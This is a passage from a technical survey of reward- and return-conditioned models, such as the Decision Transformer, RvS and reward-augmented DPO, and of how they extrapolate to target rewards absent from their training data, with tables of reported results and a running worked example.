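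Under these conditions, the difference between the actual and the target return is the sum of a small systematic bias, a random error proportional to H²/√n for n episodes, and a remainder that shrinks faster than 1/√n. Quadrupling the number of episodes halves the random error. Under suitable conditions, this error also varies smoothly with the target, so measuring the actual return for a few targets helps predict it for nearby ones. Wachi and colleagues use this to search for good targets while keeping a safety cost below a limit.

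This result extends the theorem to a much wider range of problems, but not to targets without coverage. It is also asymptotic, describing what happens for a fixed target as the number of episodes grows. A positive density therefore gives little assurance to a developer whose dataset has no episodes near that target.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Free from Bellman Completeness*, argue that once the data contain optimal episodes, return conditioning in deterministic environments only needs a network that can represent the optimal policy. Q-learning, a standard form of dynamic programming, needs a network that can also represent its intermediate estimates. They construct a series of problems where a policy network of fixed size suffices for return conditioning, while the Q-learning network has to grow in proportion to the number of states. With good coverage, return conditioning can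 therefore require a less expressive network than Q-learning.

Zhou and colleagues also consider a weaker kind of coverage, where the dataset includes every action in every state at least once but need not contain a high-return episode. They prove that this is not enough, even when transitions are deterministic. For any return-conditioned method that uses only the current state and the return-to-go, there is a problem and a dataset of this kind where the policy's return differs from the optimal one by at least 0.5.

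The proof resembles the argument about models with identical loss. It uses two problems with different reward functions that produce identical training records of state, return-to-go and action. The method must learn the same policy from both, so it fails on at least one. A better network or optimiser would not help, because the records contain nothing that distinguishes the two problems.

A Decision Transformer can use more of the history, so Zhou and colleagues treat it separately. Their dataset contains two episodes with the same mediocre return but different first actions, and the user asks for the higher, optimal return. They prove that the model falls short of it at any context length. The proof assumes that a model extrapolates to an unseen history by mixing the behaviours in its data. This is a reasonable guess about trained transformers, but the training loss does not imply it.

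To fill in the missing coverage, Zhou and colleagues use the recorded data to train one model that predicts the next state and reward and another that imitates the behaviour policy. They generate new episodes with these two models and train the return-conditioned policy on those. A generated episode can combine the good beginning of one recorded episode with the good ending of another, and so earn a return that no recorded episode did. They report that the method outperformed earlier ones on several simulated robot tasks.

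Generating episodes with a learned model of the environment can supply returns that were absent from the original data, to the extent that the model is accurate. It also makes samples much cheaper, since running a simulator costs less than running a robot. Extremely rare returns stay rare, however, because the generated episodes still come from an imitation of the behaviour policy. If that policy presses buttons at random, even a perfect simulator of Byrnes's game would need about a googol runs to get past the first boss once.

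## What do trained models do when asked for rewards they never saw?

In experiments, when the target exceeded the highest return in the data, the return a model earned sometimes kept rising, like Model A's, sometimes collapsed, like Model B's, and sometimes stayed level, like Model C's. The pattern varied with the dataset and with how the target enters the network.

### The first test above the maximum

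In 2021, Chen and colleagues gave the Decision Transformer a wide range of target returns on four Atari games and four simulated-robot tasks, and plotted the average return it earned against the target. They report that the two were highly correlated on every task and matched almost perfectly on some, including Pong and the robot tasks HalfCheetah and Walker. But a high correlation over the whole range is weak evidence about its upper end. For targets above the best recorded episode, they name only one success, the Atari game Seaquest, and conclude that the model is "sometimes capable of extrapolation".

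The Seaquest scores were low in absolute terms. On their scale a random player scores 0 and a professional scores 100, and the Seaquest plot only goes up to about 3. The plot also can't show how much of the return was due to the request. That requires a comparison with the same network trained without a return input, and Chen and colleagues did train one as a baseline for their main results:

| Game | Target, relative to the best recorded return | Decision Transformer | Same network, no return input |
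|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | about 1× | 267.5 | 138.9 |
| Pong | about 1× | 106.1 | 85.2 |
| Qbert | about 5× | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| Seaquest | about 5× | 2.5 | 2.1 |

The return input seems to have helped in Breakout and Pong but made no clear difference in Qbert and Seaquest, where the target was far outside the data. These results are averages over three training runs, and the gaps in the last two rows are no larger than the spread between runs. Data quality could also explain the contrast, since Nguyen and colleagues say the Breakout and Pong datasets contain many expert moves and describe the other two as highly suboptimal.

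Chen and colleagues also tested a case where the requested return was rare but present in the data. An agent walks through three rooms and earns a reward of 1 at the door in the last room, but only if it picked up a key in the first. Random behaviour succeeds 3.1% of the time. When asked for a return of 1, a Decision Transformer succeeded 71.8% of the time after training on 1,000 random runs and 94.6% after training on 10,000. The same network without a return input succeeded less than 2% of the time with either dataset, so the request accounted for almost all of the improvement. Imitating only the successful runs worked about as well (69.9% and 95.1%), which suggests that the request mainly selected behaviour already in the data.

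### A collapse in one network but not another

Nguyen and colleagues (2022) compared the Decision Transformer with RvS ("reinforcement learning via supervised learning"). RvS uses a multilayer perceptron, a network in which every input feeds into every unit of the first layer. Its inputs are the current state and the average reward per step that the user wants for the rest of the episode.

They trained both on three datasets for walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot. The medium dataset has a million steps from a policy about a third as good as an expert. The medium-replay dataset contains the steps an agent collected while training to that level, and most of its episodes have low returns. The medium-expert dataset combines the medium data with a million steps from an expert.

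When asked for returns above the maximum in the data, RvS still performed well if it had been trained on the medium or medium-expert dataset. On medium-replay, its return dropped quickly once the target passed a certain point. The Decision Transformer's return stayed level on all three datasets. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that reliability depends partly on the data, because a network can learn little about high returns from a dataset with few good episodes. But the data can't be the only cause, since both networks learned from the same medium-replay episodes and only RvS's return dropped.

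The way RvS updates its target may have made things worse. Suppose a user asks for a return of 5,000 over 1,000 steps, an average of 5 per step, and the robot earns only 3 per step. After 500 steps it still needs 3,500 from the remaining 500, so the input, which is the average reward needed per remaining step, has risen to 7. After 900 steps it is 23. A request that starts slightly outside the data therefore moves further outside during the episode. In a Decision Transformer, the return-to-go would fall from 5,000 to 2,300 over the same 900 steps.

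Nguyen and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on attention, which sets how much each item in a transformer's input sequence contributes to the output. The Decision Transformer receives the return and the state as separate items, so its attention layers can give the return little weight and predict the action from the states. RvS cannot discount the return this way. To test this explanation, they built a version of the Decision Transformer that joins the return and the state into a single item at each step. Over 10 training runs, the return this version earned depended strongly on the target return and fell quickly once the target left the range of the data.

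So the transformer's stability depends on how the return enters the network. It is less certain that attention is the reason. Training never included a return above the maximum, so the network can't have learned to ignore such returns specifically. If it does ignore them, that is a side effect of what it learned from the returns in its training data.

Another possible reason is a rescaling step. Chen and colleagues describe how the Decision Transformer turns each return into a vector with a linear layer and then applies layer normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard size. Doubling a large return roughly doubles the vector, but the rescaling undoes this, so the rest of the network receives nearly the same input for both returns. If the joined version also rescales its inputs, a large return would instead shrink the part of the vector that describes the state, leaving the network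 with little information about the robot's position. Both explanations predict the experiment's result.

### Staying level is not the same as succeeding

When the response is level, raising the target return no longer changes the return the model earns. Nguyen and colleagues count this as reliable because performance doesn't fall, but the model still earns less than the target. When they asked a Decision Transformer trained on walker2d medium-replay for an expert's return, which is 100 on their scale, it earned 53.4 on average.

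RvS earned 54.0 under the same conditions, so at this target it did no worse than the transformer, even though its performance collapses and the transformer's stays level. RvS fell from its own best performance, which was apparently higher than the transformer's plateau. The collapse was much more serious on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. When trained on medium-replay data and asked for expert performance, RvS scored −0.4, about what random actions earn, while the Decision Transformer scored 34.5.

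The level response is predictable, which helps developers. Setting the target too high does not hurt performance, so they don't have to find the right target by trial and error on a real robot. But the level response also makes evaluation misleading. If a model performs well when given a huge target, it may only be imitating competently by default. Running it again with a lower target would show whether the target had any effect.

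### Training the model on what to do above the maximum

Nguyen and colleagues' remedy, ConserWeightive Behavioral Cloning, changes how often the model trains on each episode and adds a penalty to the loss.

The first change, trajectory weighting, makes training sample good episodes more often. They sort the episodes into 20 bins by return and choose each bin with a probability proportional to

[s / (s + 0.01)] × exp(−g/κ).

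Here s is the share of episodes in the bin, g is the gap between the bin's average return and the highest return in the dataset, and κ is the gap between that highest return and the 90th percentile. Suppose one bin holds half of all episodes and has an average return 3κ below the maximum, while another holds one episode in a thousand and has an average return 0.1κ below it. Ordinary sampling would draw from the first bin 500 times as often as from the second. Weighted sampling would draw from the second about 1.7 times as often as from the first.

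Weighting doesn't add returns that are missing from the dataset. On walker2d medium-replay, it improved performance at high targets, but the achieved return still fell quickly once the target exceeded the dataset's maximum.

The second change, the conservative penalty, trains the network on returns in that region. For episodes in the top 5% by return, the software adds a random amount to the return, large enough to put the total at or above the dataset's maximum. It then penalises the squared difference between the network's predicted action for this inflated return and the recorded action. The network learns to respond to requests for returns above the dataset's maximum with the actions from the top 5% of episodes.

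With the penalty, the loss has terms for returns outside the data. In the robot experiments, the inflated returns extended about 3,460 points above the maximum, and the loss constrained the model's response throughout that range. The software also divides each inflated return by the number of steps remaining, so training covers the large averages that RvS receives as input late in an episode that has earned less than its target. The loss still has no terms for starting targets beyond that range.

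In the running example, the top 5% of the 1,000 pairs have recorded rewards above about 1.8, and their x values also average about 1.8. Suppose the developer trains the model to produce these x values for every target from 3.6 to 10. Ignoring the weighting, a request for 8 then gives an x of about 1.8, compared with 2.9 if the model treated 8 as 3.6 and 6.4 if it continued the trend. The penalty makes the response dependable, but it also prevents a possibly better one.

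The 5% cutoff matters for the same reason. Using only the top 1% would raise the answer to about 2.4, and using all the pairs would lower it to 0. Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern on walker2d, where cutoffs at the top 5% and top 1% worked well on all three datasets. Applying the penalty to half or all of the episodes gave poor results on the medium-replay dataset, because the network then learned to respond to requests for high rewards with actions from bad episodes.

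### How much the remedy helped

Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on nine datasets, three for each of three simulated robots. They always set the target to an expert's return and trained each model 10 times per dataset. The method raised the average score of RvS from 64.6 to 76.5 (18%) and that of the Decision Transformer from 66.7 to 71.9 (8%).

Almost two-thirds of RvS's gain came from reversing collapses on two HalfCheetah datasets, medium and medium-replay. Its scores there rose from 16.2 to 42.2 and from −0.4 to 40.4, roughly matching an unmodified Decision Transformer. RvS's original developers had reported better scores because they tuned the target for each environment. Nguyen and colleagues did not, arguing that tuning requires trial runs, which the offline setting is supposed to avoid.

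The scores with only one of the two changes show what each contributes.

| Dataset | RvS | Weighting only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| walker2d, medium | 73.3 | 54.5 | 71.3 | 73.6 |
| walker2d, medium-replay | 54.0 | 61.2 | 62.0 | 72.8 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 16.2 | 4.0 | 40.7 | 42.2 |

On the two medium datasets, weighting alone lowered the score. Adding the penalty returned the Walker2d score to its original level and raised the HalfCheetah score far above its original level. On medium-replay, where good episodes are rare, weighting and the penalty each raised the score, and combining them raised it more.

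A set of maze tasks works as a control. A simulated four-legged robot must reach a goal, and the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so a request for 1 is never above the range of the data. If the penalty works by covering unseen returns, it should make no difference here, and the average success rate was about 18% with or without it. Weighting raised the rate to 29%, because successes were scarce and the model now trained on them more often. This is one of the clearest experiments separating the effect of rare rewards from that of absent ones, although it used three training runs per maze.

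Nguyen and colleagues also compared their method with clipping, the fixed-value rule that Model C follows. The best value for clipping differs between datasets. With a single setting, the expert's return, their method did at least as well on each walker2d dataset as RvS did at the best of the four targets they tried. Its main advantage over clipping is therefore that the developer doesn't have to know the right value in advance.

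They argue that the penalty, unlike clipping, also leaves room for extrapolation, because it is only one term in the loss and is traded off against the ordinary imitation term. As evidence, they report that the method earned returns much higher than the best in the dataset on Qbert and Seaquest, where it scored 19.1 and 1.4. But Chen and colleagues' network with no return input scored 17.3 and 2.1 on the same games, with the same amount of data from the same source. If 1.4 on Seaquest is well above the best recorded return, then so is 2.1, which that network reached without being given a target.

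A model that beats its data may therefore not be extrapolating from its target. Another possible explanation is that the recorded player was a learning agent that made some moves at random to explore. An imitator that favours the most common move in each situation would leave out most of those random moves and play better than the player it copied.

### Extrapolation by coincidence

In *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, Joseph Bloom trained a single-layer Decision Transformer, small enough for its internals to be analyzed. Its task is to cross a grid to a green square while avoiding moving obstacles. Reaching the square earns up to 1, with less for slower arrivals. A collision earns −1, and running out of time earns 0. For each decision, the model receives only the current view and the target reward.

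The model behaved as requested at three targets. At −1 it reliably crashed, at 0 it usually survived without reaching the square, and at about 0.9 it usually reached the square. Between these targets, its return followed an S-shaped curve instead of matching the target. Targets between −1 and 0 never occur in the training data, so the data has a gap inside its range as well as above it. Bloom argues that responses in this gap shouldn't count against the model. No single episode can earn −0.5, so a model could meet that request only on average, for example by crashing in half of the episodes and running out of time in the other half, and nothing in the data requires such a mixture.

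When a reader asked him about the Seaquest result, he replied that an earlier model of his had also seemed to extrapolate, but that he wasn't convinced it was more than a coincidence. He suggested that for certain games, a network may learn a function from targets to behaviour that happens to extrapolate well. He would be more interested if a model behaved in a qualitatively different way at targets outside its training range.

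His analysis of the small model shows how such a coincidence could arise. The network represents the target number by multiplying it by a learned vector that favours moving forward over turning right. A larger target makes the resulting vector longer, so it favours moving forward more strongly whenever attention passes it on. Raising the target therefore often helps in a game that rewards quick arrival, but it would make the agent play worse in a game that rewards waiting for a gap between obstacles.

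Bloom had removed layer normalisation to make the analysis easier, so the vector in his model really does get longer. In a standard Decision Transformer, the rescaling would cancel most of this effect. Both designs can fit the same recorded episodes and still respond differently to a target of 10. (Researchers have studied more generally which functions a network prefers outside its data, but that work is mostly not about rewards.)

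### Tests since 2024

Recent work has questioned whether these models follow the target even within the range of their data. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024) states that the standard model cannot align the return it earns with the target. It proposes judging models by the absolute difference between the target and the earned return. By that measure, if the earned return stays flat as the target rises above the maximum in the data, the error grows with the target.

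Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, tested several variants of the Decision Transformer on simulated robots. They spaced the target returns 100 points apart and averaged 30 episodes for each. They consistently found a large gap between target and actual return, and on HalfCheetah the models barely responded to the target.

Chen and colleagues had reported an almost perfect match on HalfCheetah. The data might explain the disagreement. Chen and colleagues used medium-replay episodes, which come from an agent at many stages of learning and have widely varying returns. A dataset from a single policy has a narrow range of returns, so a network trained on it has little chance to learn what different returns look like. The history in the input could have a similar effect. Chen and colleagues suggest that a transformer can infer from the recent steps which policy produced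 the actions. If so, the return often adds little to the prediction of the next action, and ignoring it barely raises the training loss.

According to Yang and Zhang, a standard way to evaluate these models is to ask for a very large return. Published scores therefore often come from requests that the training data don't cover, though this is harmless for a model that ignores the target.

Their method adds a penalty for responding in the wrong direction. During training, it shifts the target by a random amount and compares the actions the model predicts before and after the shift, using a learned estimate of each action's return. The loss increases if a higher target produces an action with a lower estimated return, or a lower target produces one with a higher estimated return. This would penalise Model B wherever the shifts reach beyond the data, but not Model C, because the estimated return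 stays the same when a model gives the same action for both targets.

Yang and Zhang also prove that as the target grows without limit, their model's response approaches the action with the highest estimated return. The theorem assumes that the data cover every possible action. The penalty alone couldn't guarantee this, since a level response satisfies it too. Even where the theorem holds, the response to an extreme request is only as good as the learned estimate. (Methods that use a separate model to supply the missing answer raise problems of their own.)

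They report that their model can also run at requested speeds on HalfCheetah, a task it had no specific training for, when they adjust only the target return. This transfer is useful, but it doesn't clearly test unseen rewards, because the recorded robot may have run many times at a speed that had never been requested.

Earning an unseen return may also require actions absent from the data. *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) examines a single state where such actions could earn more. The Decision Transformer had difficulty choosing them, while methods that adjusted its output with estimates of each action's value could do so. A model may therefore fall short of a high target because it has learned to produce only the kinds of action in its data, regardless of how it interprets the target.

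### Language models trained on scored answers

Language models can learn from scores in much the same way. *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used a public dataset of pairs of answers that GPT-4 had scored from 1 to 10. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the usual way to train on such pairs, raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Zhang and colleagues instead made two training examples from each pair. If the answers scored 9 and 8, they asked for a 9 in one example and labelled the first answer as better, then asked for an 8 in the other and labelled the second as better. When using the trained model, they asked for a 10.

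DPO isn't maximum-likelihood training, but its loss also includes only the scores that occur in the training pairs, so it would not directly constrain the response to a score that never appeared.

The method worked well on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers against those of a reference model. The table gives the win rates, corrected for answer length.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary DPO | With scores in the prompt |
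|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 20.9% | 21.5% | 31.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B-It | 49.2% | 50.7% | 59.3% |

Relabelling doubles the number of training examples, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with half of the original pairs. The win rates were 29.6% and 53.1%, still above ordinary DPO. The differences were much smaller on six academic benchmarks. Qwen averaged 54.5, compared with 53.7 under ordinary DPO, and a Mistral model averaged 50.1, compared with 50.3.

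Zhang and colleagues describe answers with the top score as sparse in the data, not absent, so these experiments don't test an unseen reward. The request for a 10 was within the support of the training data, and the loss constrained the response, though only weakly. One of their illustrations does involve an absent score. It has a single pair of answers, scored 9 and 8, and they argue that a model which learns what distinguishes them will find it easier to generalise to 10. That is plausible, but the benchmark results don't test it. They also don't isolate the effect of the number. The model trained with scores also learned from good answers whose probability ordinary DPO lowers because the other answer in the pair was slightly better, which could account for part of the gain.

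A direct test would be to remove every answer that scored above 7, train on the rest, and compare the answers to requests for 7 and for 10. The number 10 would still have appeared many times in the language model's earlier training data, often in phrases such as "10 out of 10", so its embedding would be well trained, unlike that of a reward token that occurs nowhere in the data. The earlier training gives the model some basis for treating 10 as better than 7, though not necessarily as better by the standards of the judge who gave the scores.

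### Scored examples in the prompt

Developers can also leave the model's parameters unchanged and put the scored examples in the prompt. For the machine with two dials, they could list the settings (1, 2) with a score of 3, (3, 2) with a score of 5 and (4, 4) with a score of 8, then ask for a setting that scores higher. A capable language model will probably infer that the score is the sum of the two dial values and output something like (5, 5) or (9, 9).

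The requested score is outside the prompt, but the request isn't necessarily outside the training data. The model's training text contains a vast number of sums, rankings and improved versions of earlier attempts. A prompt that lists examples and asks for a better one resembles much of that text, even if these particular settings never occurred in it. In the running example, the model has trained only on 1,000 pairs of numbers, and a target of 8 is outside all of them. Success with the dials would therefore show that the model can apply what it learned elsewhere, not that a reward-conditioned model can respond correctly to a reward absent from all of its training.

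The scores in the prompt still don't determine the answer, because they also fit the machine whose reward drops sharply when either dial passes 4. A model that suggests (9, 9) does so because simple sums are more common than sudden drops in its training text. On the machine with the drop, that suggestion would score badly, and the developer would find out only by trying it.

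## Which inductive biases would make the extrapolation follow the reward?

A bias towards straight lines would give the user what they want in the running example, where the correct mean is 0.8r at every r. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that a common type of network continues in a straight line outside its data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that networks often give a constant answer instead. Neither tendency depends on what the reward measures, so each can suit one reward and fail on another.

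### What networks do by default

Xu and colleagues studied multilayer perceptrons with rectified linear units. Such a network computes a function made of straight pieces, so along any ray from the origin it must eventually become straight, though this could happen very far from the data. They trained networks on curved functions, then fitted straight lines to the outputs along these rays outside the training range. The lines always explained more than 99% of the variation, so the networks had become almost straight as soon as they left the data. They also proved a version of this for two-layer networks, in the idealised limit of infinite width and infinitely small training steps. Along any ray, the slope approaches a constant, and its deviation from that constant shrinks in proportion to one over the distance.

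A network of this kind can't extrapolate a function that keeps curving. In the experiments, it failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. It could extrapolate a linear function correctly if the training inputs covered every direction from the origin. When Xu and colleagues fixed one training input at a constant or restricted some to negative values, the errors outside the training data became much larger.

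In the running example, r is a single number, so there are only two directions, and the 1,000 pairs cover both. With enough data, the result of Xu and colleagues suggests a mean of 6.4 at r = 8, like Model A's. The result gives less support for that prediction with 1,000 noisy pairs, because their theorem assumes training outputs without noise. Only about 13 of the pairs have r above 2.5. A flexible network could bend towards those few points and have a slope of 0.5 or 1.1, instead of 0.8, where the data ends. If its mean at r = 3.6 is still 2.88, it would give about 5.1 or 7.7 at r = 8.

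An experiment with air-quality data shows how wide this spread can be. In *Engression*, Shen and Meinshausen (2023) trained networks to predict nitrogen oxide levels from the levels of certain hydrocarbons, using only the lowest quarter of the hydrocarbon readings. They varied the number of layers from three to nine and trained each design from ten random starting points. With ordinary least-squares training, the networks fitted the training range well, but their predictions outside it varied widely, and the variation grew with the number of layers. Knowing that the continuation will be roughly straight helps little if its slope depends on the random starting point.

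Covering every direction is also harder for a policy because its inputs include the state as well as the target return. Xu and colleagues compare the problem to a collection of photographs in which camels appear only in deserts. Similarly, a log of robot episodes may contain high returns only in states where the robot is already running fast, so the data would include no example of a high return from a standing start.

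### Falling back on a constant

Kang and colleagues studied networks with high-dimensional inputs, such as images and product reviews. They compared each network's outputs with the "optimal constant solution", the single output that minimizes training loss if the network ignores its input. Across eight datasets and three loss functions, the outputs moved closer to that solution as the inputs became less like the training data.

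They trace this to the size of the signal inside the network. During training, each layer's weights come to respond mainly to the few directions that the training inputs occupy. An unfamiliar input falls largely outside those directions, so its signal shrinks as it passes through the later layers. The output then comes mostly from the biases, the constants added at each layer, which add up to roughly the best constant answer.

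For a model that outputs a bell curve, the best constant answer has the mean and variance of all the training outputs. In the running example, that is the original distribution of x, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A model that reverted to this answer at r = 8 would get an average reward of 0. A user could detect the reversion by drawing several samples, which would vary about twice as much as samples for a target inside the data.

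It is doubtful that the running example would behave this way, because its input is one number, and a larger number doesn't point in a new direction. The weights that multiply r = 3 also multiply r = 8, so the signal grows unless a rescaling step cancels the growth. Kang and colleagues report an exception to their pattern that may work like this. They trained a network to estimate age from photographs of faces, then added speckled noise to the photographs. As the noise increased, the predictions moved away from the constant answer, towards higher ages. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles, so it treated more noise as more wrinkles and continued the trend.

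A policy seems more likely to revert to imitating the average behaviour in the log when the target reward has little effect on the rest of the network. Examples are a reward token that never occurs in the data and a transformer that gives little or no attention weight to the target return.

A developer who can predict the fallback can also try to choose it. Kang and colleagues show this with an image classifier trained to predict the reward for naming each class and for abstaining. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten classes, the network's best constant prediction is −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so it abstained more often as the images became noisier. A classifier trained only to name the right class almost never abstained.

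The same reasoning suggests a modest improvement for reward conditioning. If a developer trained only on the top 5% of the 1,000 pairs, the best constant answer would be about 1.8 instead of 0. The improvement depends on the model reverting to that constant, and Kang and colleagues say they cannot yet specify when this happens.

### A reward that turns around

So far the true reward has been x, which makes straight-line extrapolation look right. Suppose instead that the true reward equals x up to x = 4 and 8 − x beyond that. Many real rewards rise and then fall like this. Adding salt improves a soup until there is so much that it ruins the soup, and a robot that leans further forward runs faster until it falls.

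The data would hardly change. About one x in 32,000 is above 4, so 1,000 pairs have a 97% chance of containing none. In that case, if both versions of the reward use the same random draws, the two datasets are identical, and any training procedure produces the same model from both. If one x above 4 did appear, the turn would lower its recorded reward by about 0.45 on average, which is less than the standard deviation of the noise.

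The table shows what three kinds of default behaviour earn at r = 8 under each reward.

| Behaviour outside the data | Average x at r = 8 | Average reward if it is always x | Average reward if it turns at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues in a straight line | 6.4 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| Stays level from r = 3.6 | 2.88 | 2.88 | 2.88 |
| Reverts to the original distribution | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The straight line is the best of the three under the original reward, but under the turning reward it earns less than staying level. It would also confuse a user, because requesting more reward can produce less. The reward it earns rises to about 3.6 at a target of 5, where the average x is 4, and then falls by 0.8 for each further point requested. A target of 10 earns 0.

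The same construction works against any rule whose answer lies outside the recorded range of x. If we keep the reward unchanged throughout that range but make it low wherever the rule's answer falls, the rule still gives the same answer, because its data haven't changed, and gets a low reward. A rule that stays within the recorded range avoids this failure, but its reward can't exceed that of the best recorded example, about 3.2 in a typical sample of 1,000.

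Someone who knows about soup or robots has good reason to expect the reward to peak, and a reward that increases forever is itself a strong assumption. When nothing else is known, it is fair to argue that a learner should favor the straight reward because it is simpler than the turning one. The bias has to come from knowledge of the subject, since the 1,000 pairs can't supply it.

Xu and colleagues similarly found that a network extrapolates a curved function well when its basic units already resemble that function. Networks built from tanh units, which follow an S-shaped curve, could extrapolate the tanh function but not others. A two-layer network of squaring units extrapolated a quadratic function, but a four-layer one didn't, because the extra layers produce higher powers.

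Graph neural networks, which pass information along the links of a network such as a road map, can sometimes handle much larger maps than they trained on. Finding a shortest path requires repeatedly adding distances and taking the smallest total. If the architecture already takes the minimum, the network only has to learn the additions, which are linear. An ordinary network can approximate the minimum within its training range, so the training loss does little to distinguish the two architectures, even though they behave differently outside that range. Similarly, a developer who expects a reward to peak would have to build the peak into the model.

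### Limits on how fast the answer can change

Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, sort the assumptions used for extrapolation into three groups. Some fix the form of the whole function, for example as a straight line. Others assume that a property such as smoothness, periodicity or always increasing carries over from the data to the rest of the range. The rest rely on a mechanism, such as a law of physics, that also holds where there are no data.

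Shen and Meinshausen measure how much an assumption about the function itself leaves undetermined. Their measure is the largest possible disagreement, at a given distance outside the data, between two functions that satisfy the assumption and agree everywhere in the data. In the running example, that distance is 4.4, from the highest recorded reward to the target of 8.

| Assumption about the mean of x given r | Largest disagreement at r = 8 |
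|---|---|
| It is a straight line | 0 |
| Its slope is never steeper than 0.8 in either direction | 7.04 |
| It always increases | No limit |

The middle row follows from their formula, which is twice the steepest slope times the distance. This equals the gap between Models A and B, whose means at r = 8 are 6.4 and −0.64, so these two models are the worst case that a limit on steepness allows. Assuming that the mean always increases rules out Model B but still allows a curve that rises to a million just after 3.6.

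Pfister and Bühlmann propose an assumption between a fixed form and a general limit. They assume that the function's slope outside the data stays between the lowest and highest slopes inside it. (The assumption can also apply to curvature or higher derivatives.) Suppose that in the running example the mean is 2.88 at r = 3.6 and the slope appears to vary between 0.7 and 0.9. Under this assumption, the mean at r = 8 lies between 2.88 + 0.7 × 4.4 and 2.88 + 0.9 × 4.4, or about 5.96 and 6.84. Pfister and Bühlmann prove that the midpoint, here 6.4, minimizes the worst-case squared error.

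They also divide the width of this interval by the standard deviation of the noise to show how serious the extrapolation is. They advise caution when this ratio is above 1, because the uncertainty from missing data may then exceed the noise. Here the ratio is about 2. A reward-conditioned model could report such a ratio with every answer, which would be more useful than the answer alone.

One illustration uses two simulated datasets that a straight line fits about equally well, with typical errors of 0.31 and 0.30. Outside the data, the line is right for one dataset, and the interval there stays narrow. The line is misleading for the other, where the interval widens because a more flexible method can detect that the slope already varies inside the data.

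This safeguard fails for the turning reward. Up to r = 3.6 the relationship still looks straight, with a slope very close to 0.8 everywhere, so the interval at r = 8 is very narrow and sits near 6.4. The correct mean of x given a recorded reward of 8 is now about 4, because such a score most likely comes from an x near the peak plus a lot of lucky noise. Pfister and Bühlmann state clearly that their interval holds only if the slope does nothing unexpected outside the data. When that assumption fails, as it does here, the interval can be very narrow and still miss the correct value.

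### When noise carries information

Shen and Meinshausen found that noise can sometimes reveal how a function continues beyond the recorded inputs. Most statistical models apply a function to the input and then add noise to the result. Observations at r = 3.5 are then noisy versions of the function's value at 3.5, so they contain no information about its value at 4. If a model instead adds noise to the input before applying the function, noise of 0.5 turns an input of 3.5 into 4. The observation then equals the function's value at 4, even though 4 is outside the recorded range.

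To use this information, a method has to learn the whole distribution of outputs, not only their average. The spread of outputs in the middle of the data shows how large the noise is, and the highest outputs near the edge then show the function's values a little beyond the data. Shen and Meinshausen prove that unlimited data determine the distribution at every input if the function always increases and the noise is unbounded and independent of the input. If the noise is instead added after the function is applied, the same assumptions do not determine the distribution at inputs outside the data.

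Their method, engression, trains a neural network with a loss that compares whole distributions. On the air-quality data, it predicted well for some distance above the training range before it began to drift, with every number of layers they tried. But the theorem holds for any loss that is lowest only at the true distribution, including the one that maximum-likelihood training uses. The extra information about unseen inputs comes from assuming where the noise enters.

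Recorded rewards have a similar structure. If a judge adds noise to the true reward, then x depends on the recorded reward minus that noise, so the noise is inside the function. However, the theorem requires noise that is independent of the input, here the recorded reward, and high recorded rewards usually include positive noise. The running example avoids this problem because everything in it follows a bell curve, so we can rewrite it as x = 0.8(r + noise), where the new noise is independent of r and has a standard deviation of about 0.56.

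Even then, the largest x among 1,000 is about 3.2, which equals 0.8 × 4, so the pairs cover the function only up to about 4. The range from 4 to 8 still requires extrapolation. A reward that changes direction would also break the theorem's assumption, because two different values of x would earn the same reward.

### A guarantee for a whole generator

Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion*, proved a result for a complete reward-conditioned model. They used a diffusion model, which generates an example by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. At each step the model follows its estimate of the "score", a technical term for the direction in which the probability of an example rises fastest. (It has nothing to do with a judge's score.)

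The method starts with a small set of examples with noisy rewards and a much larger set without rewards. It fits a reward function to the small set, uses that function to label the large one, and trains a diffusion model on the newly labeled data with the reward as an extra input. The user then asks for a target reward a.

The main theorem makes three assumptions:

- Each example has D coordinates but lies on a flat subspace with only d dimensions, just as every point on a tabletop needs three coordinates in a room but only two on the table.
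- On the subspace, the true reward is a linear function of position. An example that leaves the subspace suffers a penalty that grows with the distance.
- Positions on the subspace follow a bell curve.

Yuan and colleagues use protein design to motivate the penalty. The subspace represents the biological constraints that natural proteins obey, and a generated protein that violates them may be unstable even if it looks good otherwise.

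These assumptions determine the right answer for every target. The average position of examples with predicted reward a is a fixed vector multiplied by a. With one dimension and a noise variance of 0.25, that vector is the number 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8. The running example is therefore a special case of the paper's formula, and the paper assumes the straight line that the 1,000 pairs couldn't establish.

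The remaining error comes from learning with limited data. Yuan and colleagues show that the average true reward falls short of a by at most the sum of three terms.

| Source of error | How it grows with the target a | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| The learned reward function differs from the true one | Roughly in proportion to a, when a is large | More examples with rewards |
| The model generates the wrong distribution of positions on the subspace | In proportion to a below d, and to a² above d | More examples without rewards |
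| Generated examples leave the subspace and suffer the penalty | Depends on how steep the penalty is | A better estimate of the subspace |

The middle row's growth rates apply to the special case where the spread of positions on the subspace is known. That term shrinks only with the sixth root of the number of unlabelled examples, so halving it takes 64 times as many. When the target is above d, doubling it quadruples the term, and keeping the term at its old size takes 4⁶, or 4,096, times as many unlabelled examples.

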